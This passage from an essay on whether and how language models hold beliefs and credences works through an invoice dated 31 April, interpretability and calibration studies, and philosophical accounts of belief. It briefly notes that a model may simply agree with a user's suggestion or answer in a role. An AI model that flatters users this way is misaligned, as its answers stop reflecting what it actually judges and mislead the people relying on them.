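Elga and Rayo allow one person to have different credences depending on whether a word is salient, so they would question whether there is a single credence to measure. On their approach, the 0.97 for the invoice describes the model only when someone has asked.

### Measuring which answer dominates

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with a control of this sort. They asked Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B factual questions that each model could answer correctly. Before each question, they put a sentence that favoured a wrong answer, such as a claim that New York is the capital of France. The model reasoned in writing and then gave a final answer.

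To see which answer figured more in the reasoning, they copied the model's activations from one position and layer into a separate run of the same model, in place of "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They repeated this with several insertion points, and if any of the resulting texts named Paris, they counted Paris as present at that position and layer. An answer's "belief dominance" is the share of positions and layers at which it is present. The right answer's dominance minus the wrong answer's is positive when the right answer is present at more of them. The table gives the median difference for some of the conditions, with 300 examples per model.

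| What came with the question | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the wrong answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The wrong answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The same, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The same, credited to *Encyclopedia Britannica* | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The wrong answer, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

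The neutral mentions named a wrong answer without giving the model any reason to think it was correct. For example, "Ankara is a city" came before a question about the capital of Afghanistan. These mentions lowered the difference by 0.11 in Gemma and 0.12 in Llama. Stating the wrong answer as fact, which gave the model apparent evidence for it, lowered the difference by a further 0.69 in Gemma and 0.28 in Llama.

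Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues describe dominance as a kind of "internal confidence", which would make it closer to credence. The difference correlated with the scores the model gave the two answers just before choosing, at about 0.7 in Llama and about 0.4 in Gemma. The researchers also amplified the losing answer's activations during the reasoning. This moved the scores in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases across the factual questions and a second task about what a pronoun refers to, counting cases where the final answer stayed the same. Chance would give 50%.

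I still read dominance mainly as a measure of salience. The procedure detects the words "New York", and a model explaining why New York isn't the capital of France has New York in its activations too. Averaging over the whole reasoning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The models often gave the right answer while the wrong one remained clearly detectable, so an answer can remain quite salient even when the model rejects it. Credence and salience would correlate anyway, because a model tends to write more about the answer it will give.

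The measure is also relative, since it uses only positions where at least one of the two answers was present. Over all positions, the median difference with nothing added falls to 0.10 in Gemma and 0.15 in Llama. Every run began with a direct question, so the results concern salience after asking. For the invoice, researchers would have to apply the method to the summary, before anyone mentioned the date, and look for something like "30 days" or "invalid".

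A simpler idea is to ask the model how salient something is, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tried something close to this. They showed each model 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to an answer's dominance, without explaining the labels, and then had it label new questions. The models labelled 42% to 54% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 33% by chance, but Llama did no better than chance on the pronoun task. When the researchers inserted the wrong answer's activations without changing the text, Gemma gave that answer the top label in 47% of cases instead of 17%, so the labels didn't depend on the wording alone. But a method that is right about half the time can't establish what a model was doing with one particular invoice.

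### The evidence behind a credence

Two people can have the same credence and respond very differently to the next piece of evidence. Suppose someone initially considers every rate of heads equally likely for a coin. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, their credence that the next toss will be heads should be (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One head in two tosses gives 0.5, and so do 20 heads in 40. If the next toss is heads, the first credence rises to 0.6 and the second only to 0.51.

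*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the content of a belief, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that prediction is worth. The researchers measured both in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Each model read about earlier tosses of a coin, either in a record that listed every outcome or in a summary that gave only the totals. The two formats are the same evidence for an ideal observer. The researchers then added new tosses, usually 16, and measured how far the prediction moved.

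To calculate the weight, they vary the share of heads in the old tosses and in the new ones, and estimate how strongly the final prediction depends on each. If *a* is the effect of the old share, *S* the effect of the new share and *m* the number of new tosses, the weight is *m* × *a*/*S*. An ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones has *a* = 64/82 and *S* = 16/82, so the weight is 64, which correctly matches the number of old tosses.

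The most direct test paired records and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to nearly the same estimate, within 0.02, and added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models run locally, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the other, and in Qwen3-32B the two moved by similar amounts. Across all nine models, the 64 tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new tosses when given as a record, and 9 to 151 when given as a summary. The largest models' figures were no closer to 64 than those of the smallest.

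The wording of the question also changed the belief's weight. After a source told Qwen3-32B the coin's rate of heads, the resulting belief carried as much weight as 77 observations when the question asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses. It carried the weight of 5.5 observations when the question asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, although the two questions have the same correct answer.

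Li and colleagues think that these models keep no running count of their evidence and work out its weight each time by rereading the text. In one test, they hid the first 48 outcomes of a 64-toss record from everything that came after the record. Llama-3.1-8B had processed the last 16 outcomes while the first 48 were still visible, but its prediction now followed the record only 34% as closely as before, and the weight it gave the evidence fell to 29% of its earlier value. When three of the Qwen models reasoned first and wrote out the counts, they gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses came as a record or a summary. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record.

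The study also gives a good reason to be careful about inferring from a model's answers that something it read had no effect. After Llama-3.1-8B read a record of 64 coin tosses, the probability it assigned to heads on the next toss followed the record with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would mean following it fully. When the researchers asked the same model how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, the slope was 0.02, so direct questioning alone would have suggested that the record made almost no difference.

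The invoice figures leave out a third property, weight, which is how well a credence holds up against new evidence. A model could reach a credence of 0.97 because it knows the calendar, or because the user remarked that the accounting software had rejected the date. If the supplier then wrote to insist that the date was right, the credence based on the calendar should hardly change, but the one based on the user's remark might fall a long way. A follow-up message with new evidence might show which kind of credence the model had, but the 0.97 and the 4 summaries would not.

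The coin results may not apply to the calendar example, because Li and colleagues tested only beliefs set in the prompt or the activations. A model's knowledge of April comes from training, so it has no passage in the email to reread. Li and colleagues suggest training two models to make the same prediction, one on examples and the other on the probability itself, and comparing how quickly each changes its prediction when given contrary evidence.

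## Whether an answer shows that the belief was there before the question

When the user asks about the invoice dated 31 April and the model replies that the date is impossible, it is tempting to conclude that the model believed this all along. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The answer expresses a judgment that the model is making at that moment, namely that the date is impossible.
2. The question gave the model neither evidence that the date is impossible nor any new reasoning that leads there.
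3. Anyone who makes a judgment under those conditions was already disposed to make it.
4. To be disposed to judge that something is true is to believe it.

In everyday life, an answer often does show that the belief was there before the question. If you ask a friend where the spare key is and she says "under the flowerpot", she knew this before you asked. She couldn't have got the answer from your question, and she could hardly have worked it out on the spot. The invoice case is harder because the model could have worked out its answer on the spot.

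### Whether the answer expresses a judgment

People sometimes say things they don't believe. Schwitzgebel gives several examples in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*. Joe believes there is beer in his fridge but is too stingy to admit it to a thirsty guest. Other people agree with a sentence they don't really understand, or deceive themselves.

Language models often answer in a role. A model playing a clerk in a fantasy kingdom where every month has 31 days will accept the invoice's date, but this doesn't show what it believes about the real calendar. A model may also simply agree with the user, in which case it would answer yes to "That date's wrong, isn't it?" whether or not it already believed the date was wrong.

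These worries weaken inferences from false answers more than inferences from true ones. A role can easily explain a false answer, but it is much harder for a role to explain a run of correct answers on points the prompt doesn't mention, because the model needs the information to play the part. If an answer also stays the same when researchers change the role and the user's apparent opinion, neither is likely to be producing it.

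### What the question brings with it

The question "April has only 30 days, so is this date possible?" gives the model a premise. "Is this date possible?" is better, but people seldom ask this about dates that are fine, so the question still suggests a problem. A simple control is to ask the same question about an invoice dated 30 April. If the model says "impossible" 97% of the time for 31 April and 2% of the time for 30 April, the hint alone can't explain the answer.

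A question can also help without providing evidence. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, ask whether any English word ends in the letters "MT". Many people can't think of one, although they can spell "dreamt". The question "Is 'dreamt' an English word ending in MT?" is easy because it gives them the word to check. The user's question about the invoice is similarly easy because it specifies the date and the possible fault. "Is anything odd about this email?" would be closer to the original puzzle.

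New reasoning is harder to rule out than new evidence. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz describes explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why adding up a number's digits shows whether it is divisible by 3. A two-digit number with digits *a* and *b* is 10*a* + *b*, which equals 9*a* + (*a* + *b*). Since 9*a* is always divisible by 3, the number is divisible by 3 exactly when *a* + *b* is. Schwarz says his daughter already knew everything he told her, and the explanation only helped her make it explicit.

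The user's question could do the same for the model with far less help, because the reasoning is much shorter. If the reply begins "April has 30 days, so", it shows some of the reasoning. If the reply is a single word, the model may have made the inference while computing that word or much earlier. The second premise is therefore least secure when the conclusion takes little reasoning to reach.

### One reply and a stable disposition

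A single reply is only one sample. Someone who starts with no idea how often the model would say "impossible" can apply the previous section's formula for coin tosses. After one such reply, the estimated chance of getting the same answer again is two-thirds, and after 20 in a row it is about 95%. Researchers can easily repeat the question because they can restart the model from exactly the same text. But repetition shows only how the model responds to that text, and a different wording might give a different result.

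An event that seems to reveal a disposition may instead have created it. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device attached to a dead wire that makes the wire live whenever something touches it. Current flows on contact, but the wire wasn't live beforehand. In the same way, a question might create a person's readiness to make a judgment at the moment it calls on that readiness.

This is less of a worry for language models. The question doesn't change the weights or the activations already computed for the email, and these and the question together determine how likely each reply is. Once researchers account for the randomness, they can say that the model was already disposed to give its usual answer. But a model that correctly multiplies 17 by 23 was also already disposed to give its answer, so the third premise is safe only because it is a weak claim.

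### Being ready to judge and believing

The argument then depends mostly on the fourth premise, and Audi's distinction between having a belief and being ready to form one is a direct objection to it. Elga and Rayo's puzzle suggests a way of telling the two apart. If someone had told you that "dreamt" ends in "MT" before you were asked, you might have thought "I knew that already", whereas few people would think this on hearing that 17 × 23 is 391.

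On this test, most people already believe that there is no 31 April. But if a colleague points out that an invoice on their desk is dated 31 April, they are more likely to think "so it is" than "I knew that already", which suggests that they did not believe it beforehand. This seems right. The test is hard to apply to a model, though, because "I knew that already" would be another answer to a prompt, and the same points about answers would apply to it.

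Another problem is that readiness to judge is only one part of believing. Schwitzgebel writes that, for many people he knew at college, he can say whether a suggested surname is right but can't always produce the name himself or use it without a cue. A model that recognises the impossible date only when someone points to it may also have only part of the belief.

### When the answer is wrong or missing

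Conversely, failing to answer a question correctly doesn't show that the belief is absent. In an example from Elga and Rayo, Jack rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. When asked for the name of the person in 23-H, he groans and can't produce it. But when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she's the person in 23-H. The edited GPT-J had the same one-way pattern. It put the Eiffel Tower in Rome but couldn't name a tower when prompted with Rome.

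Memory can also fail by degrees. Schwitzgebel describes gradually forgetting an old telephone number. At first he could recite it easily, then he needed some effort, and by the time of writing he needed a prompt. Later he might only recognize it in a list. Whether he seems to know the number depends on how much help the question gives, so failing to answer one question is weak evidence that he has forgotten it completely.

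In these cases the person merely fails to come up with an answer, but Schiller, in *Phenomenal Dispositions*, argues that someone can believe one thing while being disposed to judge the opposite. In Schiller's example, Tom leaves his office keys at the gym and sets off for his office, intending to unlock the door. If someone asked whether he had his keys, he would realise that he had left them at the gym. Schiller holds that, until then, Tom believes they are in his pocket. If so, believing something does not guarantee that one would judge it true on considering it.

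Schiller rejects the reply that Tom believed all along that the keys were at the gym, because this supposed belief plays no part in what Tom does, while the proposition that the keys are in his pocket plays the part that beliefs normally play. To rule out that Tom is just acting out of habit, Schiller adds that Tom considers stopping at his car, whose key is on the same ring, and decides to use a side door that needs a key. A habit of walking to the office wouldn't explain these plans.

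Schiller also compares Tom with a man who does have his keys and sets off in the same way. We would say that this second man believes he has them, and Schiller argues that the two don't differ psychologically. That seems too strong, because Tom couldn't realise his mistake when asked unless he had kept some trace of putting the keys in the cupholder and not picking them up. The two men differ in what they remember, even if the difference hasn't yet affected what they do.

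Suppose the model files the invoice between those of 30 April and 1 May, schedules a reminder for 31 April, and then says that the date is impossible as soon as the user asks. On Schiller's view, the model may have believed before the question that the date was real. It would then have changed its mind when asked, and inferring its earlier belief from its answer would give the opposite of what it had believed.

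Schiller argues against the view that believing is simply a disposition to make conscious judgments. Schiller acknowledges that the objection doesn't apply to dispositional theories that also include behaviour, such as Schwitzgebel's. On such a theory, Tom's walk to the office can be evidence of what he believes, along with what he would say.

### Asking about the belief instead of the fact

Asking a model "Do you believe that this date is impossible?" may not probe its state any more directly than asking "Is this date possible?" Gareth Evans gave a reason for this doubt in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider governments and armies rather than your own mind, just as you would if they had asked whether there will be one.

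When asked whether it believes that April 31 is an impossible date, a model that answers in this way will compare 31 with the number of days in April and then say that it does, whether or not it had made the comparison before.

In *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005), Nishi Shah and David Velleman point out that someone who asks themselves whether they believe something may want to know what they already believe or may be making up their mind. Asking can reveal an existing belief, but only if the person notes what they are spontaneously inclined to answer without reasoning about it, because reasoning might change the state they are trying to detect.

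A defender of Evans can say that the answer is still true, because the person believes it by the time they give it. That is a good defence of the answer as a report of what they believe at that moment, but it doesn't show what they believed a minute earlier.

Researchers can try to follow Shah and Velleman's advice by making the model answer at once in a single word. This prevents written reasoning, but the model might still compare 31 with 30 before it produces that word. Asking "Did you think the date was impossible when you wrote the summary?" isn't enough either. The model might use Evans's method and answer by thinking about the calendar, in which case it would say yes whenever the date was impossible, whether or not it had thought so earlier.

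### Opinions put together at the moment of asking

Survey researchers have long worried that their questions produce the opinions they seem to measure. Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) analysed interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

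When people were asked whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, their answers four years apart agreed about as well as their answers two years apart. If people had simply changed their minds, the answers four years apart should have agreed less well. Converse concluded that a small group had stable opinions on this question and that the rest answered more or less at random. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that much of the instability could come from vague questions, which might get different answers even from people whose attitudes hadn't changed.

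John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) offers an explanation between these two. On his account, most people have no finished opinion on most issues. They have considerations that often conflict, and they answer by averaging the ones that happen to come to mind. They therefore form the opinion during the interview from considerations they already had.

This explains why the order of questions can matter so much. In a 1948 American survey, about 37% of people said that the United States should admit communist reporters when that question came first, compared with 73% when they had just been asked about admitting American reporters to the Soviet Union. The earlier question made fairness between the two countries relevant, and many people then applied that principle to the later question.

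Researchers can separate these explanations more clearly in a model than in a person, because a model can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier answers. Suppose they ask a model whether the invoice looks fraudulent. If it says yes in about half of 100 runs with identical wording, it resembles the people who, in Converse's view, answered at random. If it says yes 95% of the time after a question about scams and 10% of the time after a question about typing errors, Zaller's account fits better. These findings give much less reason to doubt the model's answer about the length of April, which is a settled fact with no conflicting considerations to average.

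### A table instead of a yes or no

Elga and Rayo think that "does she believe it?" is often too crude a question. They compare an ordinary phone book with a reverse one, which lists the same entries by number. Both contain the same information, but only the reverse book lets someone who has a number quickly find out whose it is.

They propose describing a person's state of mind with an access table. Each row pairs an elicitation condition, a situation in which the person has to answer or act, with the information available for immediate use in that situation. Jack's table would have "the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden" in the row for questions that supply her name, and nothing relevant in the row for questions that supply the apartment number.

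The conditions in an access table can include tasks other than answering questions. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with brain damage who can't report the angle of a slot or turn a card to match it, yet easily posts the card through the slot. Cyclists usually begin a right turn by steering left, but when they explain how to turn, most say to steer right. An access table can have one row for what people do and another for what they say.

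For the invoice, the table might look like this for an imaginary model:

| Elicitation condition | What the model does | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks how many days April has | Answers 30 | April has 30 days |
| The user asks for the invoice's date | Answers 31 April | The invoice bears the date 31 April |
| The user asks for the deadline 14 days after 20 April | Answers 4 May | April has 30 days |
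| The user asks for the invoices in date order | Puts this one between 30 April and 1 May | The invoice bears the date 31 April |
| The user asks for a summary of the email | Repeats the date without comment | The invoice bears the date 31 April; the summary doesn't settle whether anything more is available |
| The user asks whether the invoice's date is possible | Answers no | The invoice's date is impossible |

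The table describes the model before the user asks anything, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. The model could use the information that the date is impossible to answer the last question, but apparently not to put the invoices in order. Knowing this is more informative than a yes or no about whether the model believed the date was impossible.

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* gives each row its own credences, and a rational agent in a given situation does whatever has the highest expected utility by the credences in that row. To fill in a row, researchers therefore have to assume something about what the model is trying to do. If it was trying to produce a correct list and gave the date a 0.97 chance of being impossible, it should have flagged the invoice, but if it was only trying to produce an ordered list, it could have had the same credence without flagging it.

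Elga and Rayo consider the objection that Jack has no belief about 23-H until someone asks. They reply that something in his mind must explain why he then answers so quickly. If it is a memory that becomes a belief only when he recalls it, the theory still has to specify which questions would make him recall it, which is the information an access table contains.

The table doesn't distinguish retrieval (answering from a conclusion the model had already represented) from fresh inference (drawing the conclusion only after the question). Elga and Rayo accept this and borrow a comparison from Rohit Parikh. A customer who wants a book quickly may not care whether the seller has it in a warehouse or prints it to order. But someone who wants to know whether the model had already noticed the date does care about the difference, and would need evidence from inside the model as well as its answers.

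### Criticisms of access tables

An access table with a separate row for every possible prompt explains little, because it merely lists what the model does. Elga and Rayo say the rows should be fine enough to capture most of a person's rational dispositions and coarse enough to describe them systematically. They don't require the rows to match parts of the mind. For a language model, a reasonable test is whether a table drawn up from some prompts predicts the responses to others, which it can't do if every small change of wording needs a new row.

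A more technical objection concerns what else has to be in a row. Elga and Rayo want to allow for people who make obvious inferences but miss difficult ones. This is impossible with a single set of credences. If *A* entails *B*, a coherent person's credence in *A* can't exceed their credence in *B*. A long proof is a chain of obvious steps from *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, so anyone who gets every step right has

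credence in *A*₁ ≤ credence in *A*₂ ≤ … ≤ credence in *A*ₙ

and therefore also respects the entailment from *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, however hard it is to see. Their solution is to divide the credences among different rows.

Bjerring and Tang (2023) reply in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that the problem comes back within each row. If a person has a few premises and the relevant rules of inference available in the same row, everything that follows from them must be available there too.

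This could easily happen with the invoice. Suppose the model works out the payment deadline of 4 May in its summary and also repeats that the invoice is dated 31 April. It has then used the length of April and the invoice's date in a single task. The row for that task should therefore also contain the conclusion that the date is impossible, but nothing in the summary suggests that it does.

Elga and Rayo could divide the task into two rows, one for working out the deadline and one for copying the date. Bjerring and Tang call this extreme fragmentation. Their main objection is that if information can be split up so finely, nothing guarantees that a person will draw even trivial conclusions. Elga and Rayo could also appeal to attention, since they hold that someone can attend to a sentence without attending to its parts. The model might treat "31 April" as a label to copy, without treating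 31 as a number of days. This is plausible for the invoice, but it isn't clear that it would work for every case Bjerring and Tang have in mind.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* suggests explaining the failure by how a system processes its representations, without dividing its beliefs. It uses Stalnaker's example of a machine with one part that detects whether a first number is odd or even and another that does the same for a second number. Together, the two parts contain enough information to determine whether the sum is odd or even, but nothing the machine does depends on this until someone adds a third part that combines their results. In the invoice case, the missing part would compare the day with the length of the month.

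This is a better explanation of the summary, because it allows the model to use both premises in one task without combining them. Schwarz also calls fragmentation a crude simplification. He points out that a person can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight, which a division into fragments doesn't explain. He thinks the general problem is retrieving information in the format a task needs, which can fail for many reasons, such as poor indexing.

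### In-between belief

An access table doesn't by itself determine what someone believes. Elga and Rayo reject the view that a person believes whatever is available in at least one row. Bjerring and Tang quote their reason, that a person stuck on the "dreamt" puzzle would then be confident both that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling and that it isn't. Elga and Rayo's own guideline, which comes from Schwitzgebel, is that we should say someone believes something if we can predict from their table enough of the ways of acting and reacting that people associate with that belief.

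"Enough" leaves room for cases in between. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Ellen studied Spanish at school and sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. But she correctly uses words such as "anarquista" as masculine when talking about a man. She would stop agreeing with the rule if such a word came to mind, but usually none does. Schwitzgebel says it isn't quite right to say either that she believes the rule or that she doesn't.

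Ellen confidently states the rule and confidently breaks it, whereas someone with a credence of 0.6 would hesitate, so her state isn't a middling credence. In Schwitzgebel's view, once we know how she would respond in all these situations, there is nothing more to learn about what she really believes. Someone who thinks that beliefs are inner representations would disagree and want to find out whether the rule is represented in her head.

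A language model's verdict can also depend on the prompt. Chalmers says that such a model, on the face of it, makes different judgments at different times. This leaves open what the model believes between prompts. One possible answer is that it is partway to a belief, as Schwitzgebel describes Ellen. That description fits a model best when the changes follow a pattern, as Ellen's do. If the verdict changes between runs of exactly the same prompt, the model may not be even partway to a belief.

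The imaginary model in the table does follow a pattern. It recognises the problem when someone points to the date and otherwise treats the date as real. Schwitzgebel thinks the best way to describe such a case depends on why we want to know. He gives the example of a child who has learned that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure who the Pilgrims were. We might say she believes this if we are predicting her score in a quiz on dates, but hesitate in other contexts. Likewise, a bookkeeper can treat the model as believing that the date is impossible if the plan is to ask it about each date, but not if the plan is to rely on it to catch bad dates unprompted.

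## Ways of asking, and what each one measures

Researchers question language models in several ways, and the entries in an access table depend on which one they use. The methods would mostly agree on a proposition that can be checked against a calendar, so this example uses a less certain one about the same invoice, that the supplier mistyped the date. The table gives invented results for one model.

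| Method | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | Did the supplier mistype the date? | Yes |
| Forced choice | Is the date a typing error or a sign of fraud? | A typing error |
| Open question | Why might the invoice bear this date? | Names a software fault first and a typing error second |
| Stated probability | How likely is it that the supplier mistyped the date? | 85% |
| Stated probability of the negation | How likely is it that the supplier did not mistype the date? | 25% |
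| Token probabilities | Did the supplier mistype the date? | "Yes" 0.60, "Sure" 0.03, "No" 0.07, "Probably" 0.20, everything else 0.10 |
| Repeated samples | The same question 100 times, with written reasoning before each answer | 70 yes, 30 no |

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) distinguish three techniques for finding a model's credence. Researchers can ask the model to state its confidence, see how consistently it answers across repeated samples, or read off the probabilities it gives to words such as "True". Keeling and Street think researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. They find it plausible but unproven that models have credences, and they doubt that any of the three techniques reliably tracks them.

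### Answers without a number

A yes-or-no question measures whether a model accepts a claim, but not how confident it is. Models with credences of 0.55 and 0.99 could both answer yes. A general tendency to say "yes" or "no" can also distort the answer, as it may have done in Yan and colleagues' test.

A forced choice compares only the options offered. A model that chooses "a typing error" over "a sign of fraud" might have credences of 0.9 and 0.05 in them, or 0.3 and 0.01 if it gives a software fault the highest credence. The order of the options may also matter. If a model picks "a typing error" in 90% of runs when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, order changes the rate by 30 percentage points. Averaging the two rates to get 75% removes the effect only if coming first raises the rate as much as coming second lowers it.

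An open question doesn't suggest an answer, so it comes closest to showing what the model would bring up unprompted, but the reply is harder to interpret. The model in the table might name the software fault first because it believes that explanation is more likely, or because it is less obvious and so more worth mentioning. Researchers also have to decide whether a long, hedged reply asserts the proposition, and they often use another model to do this.

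### Stated probabilities

Asking for a probability gives a number directly, but each number is only one sample. Keeling and Street therefore conclude that a single report can't directly indicate a credence. They find it more plausible to infer a credence of about 95% if 95% is the most common reply in 100 runs and nearly all the other replies are within two percentage points of it.

Researchers usually judge stated probabilities by their calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives an 80% probability are correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence in their preferred answers was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 points.

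An average can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and another 100 at 60%, of which 70 are right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, although it is wrong by 10 points in each group. Researchers therefore also calculate the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the size of the gaps:

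expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For this model, the result is 0.10.

One of the six sets, LifeEval, lets researchers vary the difficulty without changing the subject. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the correct probability from American life tables. The models' stated confidence rose as the margin widened, but less than the correct probability did. For the 1-year margin, they stated 34.2% on average when the correct figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

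On LifeEval, the probabilities models stated correlated with the correct ones at an average of 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. Those six also gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their replies, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. The 85% in the table may be rounded in the same way, so a difference of two or three points between it and another method's figure would mean very little.

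Calibration is still uneven in newer models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models scored better than the human tester, while several did worse than a calibrated-random baseline. More reasoning effort generally helped, but newer models weren't always better calibrated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes part of the problem to stated confidences that start out bunched together, which leaves too little variety for later training to use.

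Good calibration doesn't show that a model is reporting its credence. A model that is right 80% of the time and says "80%" to everything is perfectly calibrated, though its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Keeling and Street cite a similar worry, that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. Conversely, a poorly calibrated model could be faithfully reporting credences that are themselves poorly judged. Calibration measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but not the model's internal state or whether the model acts on the number it gives.

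A model's numerical confidence rating can also leave out information that the model has. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their probability over possible outputs distinguishes right answers from wrong ones much better. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training a model to state calibrated confidence sharpens a signal that was already there. If so, the confidence the model stated before training was a poor guide to what it could have reported.

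### Token probabilities

Instead of drawing an answer, researchers can read the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. To get from these to a credence, they need what Keeling and Street call a bridge principle. The simplest takes the probability of "Yes" as the credence, which gives 0.60 for the model in the table. This ignores other ways of agreeing. Adding "Sure" gives 0.63, but the corresponding figure for "No" is 0.07, so the two don't sum to 1. The usual remedy is to divide by the total for both answers:

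credence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.07) = 0.90

*EpiCaR* (2026) measures a model's confidence in its own work by having it write out its reasoning and an answer, then asking it in a further prompt whether the answer is correct.

Keeling and Street object that the formula leaves out words such as "Probably", which also express an attitude to the proposition. They see no obvious way to combine the strength of the word with the probability of the model producing it. If we counted "Probably" as a credence of 0.7, the result for the invoice would be 0.86, but we have no basis in the model's output for choosing 0.7.

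This objection matters less if the prompt allows only yes or no and almost all the probability goes to those two words. A more serious problem is that a person who is 85% sure the supplier mistyped the date, and who has to answer yes or no, will say yes every time. A model that answered the same way would give "Yes" a probability close to 1. The 0.90 therefore measures how likely the model is to say yes, which may be quite different from its credence.

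Researchers can also skip the question and compare the probabilities a model assigns to two statements, such as "April has 30 days" and "April has 31 days". In 2023, Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared such direct measurements with prompts that asked models about language, and found that the direct measurements generally revealed more of what the models had learned. The models they tested are now old. The method can also mislead, since a model can assign a sentence a high probability merely because its wording is common.

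### Agreement across repeated samples

The third technique treats the share of runs that give an answer as the model's credence in it. When the answer is a single token, this provides no more information than the token probabilities, since the shares approach those probabilities as the number of runs grows. It is more useful for longer answers, or when the model reasons before answering.

The share depends on settings that have nothing to do with the invoice. The model first gives each token *k* a score *x*ₖ, and the temperature *T* determines how the scores become probabilities:

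*p*ₖ = exp(*x*ₖ/*T*) / Σᵢ exp(*x*ᵢ/*T*)

Suppose "Yes" is nine times as likely as "No" at a temperature of 1. It is then 81 times as likely at 0.5 and three times as likely at 2. Among runs that give one of these two answers, the share of "Yes" is 90% at a temperature of 1, 98.8% at 0.5 and 75% at 2, even though the model and the question are the same. Another setting, top-p, limits sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, only "Yes" would be left in the table's example, and the model would appear completely certain.

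Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the value typically used in training, and no top-p restriction. They add that this still doesn't explain why a credence should show up as a frequency of answers. Their case for a temperature of 1 also seems weaker for a finished assistant, because it relies on the probabilities being estimates of how text continues, and developers later train assistants to give answers that people approve of.

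Keeling and Street also note that the three techniques have connected limitations. A stated probability, a token probability and a share of samples all come from the same output probabilities, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measures.

### Whether the numbers fit together

The stated probabilities in the table are 85% for the proposition and 25% for its negation. They sum to 110%, whereas rational credences would sum to 100%. Rounding could explain some of the excess. Each question may also have drawn attention to reasons in favour of the possibility it names. Or the model may have read "did not mistype" as suggesting that the supplier chose the date deliberately, in which case the second question wasn't about the exact negation. Whatever the cause, at least one of the figures can't be taken at face value.

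The two questions should be asked in separate conversations, because otherwise the model can subtract its first answer from 100%. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven recent models this way about records supplied in the prompt. Probabilities that should have summed to 1 came close, with a median gap of at most 0.02 for every model. Potash cites work from 2024 in which models broke similarly simple rules, so models may have improved somewhat since then.

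Potash's main test is harder. In one example, several sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and some sources are more careful than others. A model gives the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a particular newspaper is careful, and the probability of closure if it is careful and if it is careless. The correct values satisfy

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

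where 0.258 is the probability that the newspaper is careful and 0.307 is the probability of closure. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the figures implied by its other answers by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

Larger inconsistencies tended to accompany larger errors in every model, so the test can flag unreliable answers even when no one knows the correct answer. Passing the test is weak evidence of a stored credence, because a model without a stored credence about the plant would also pass if it calculated correctly after each question.

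### Wording, and reasoning before the answer

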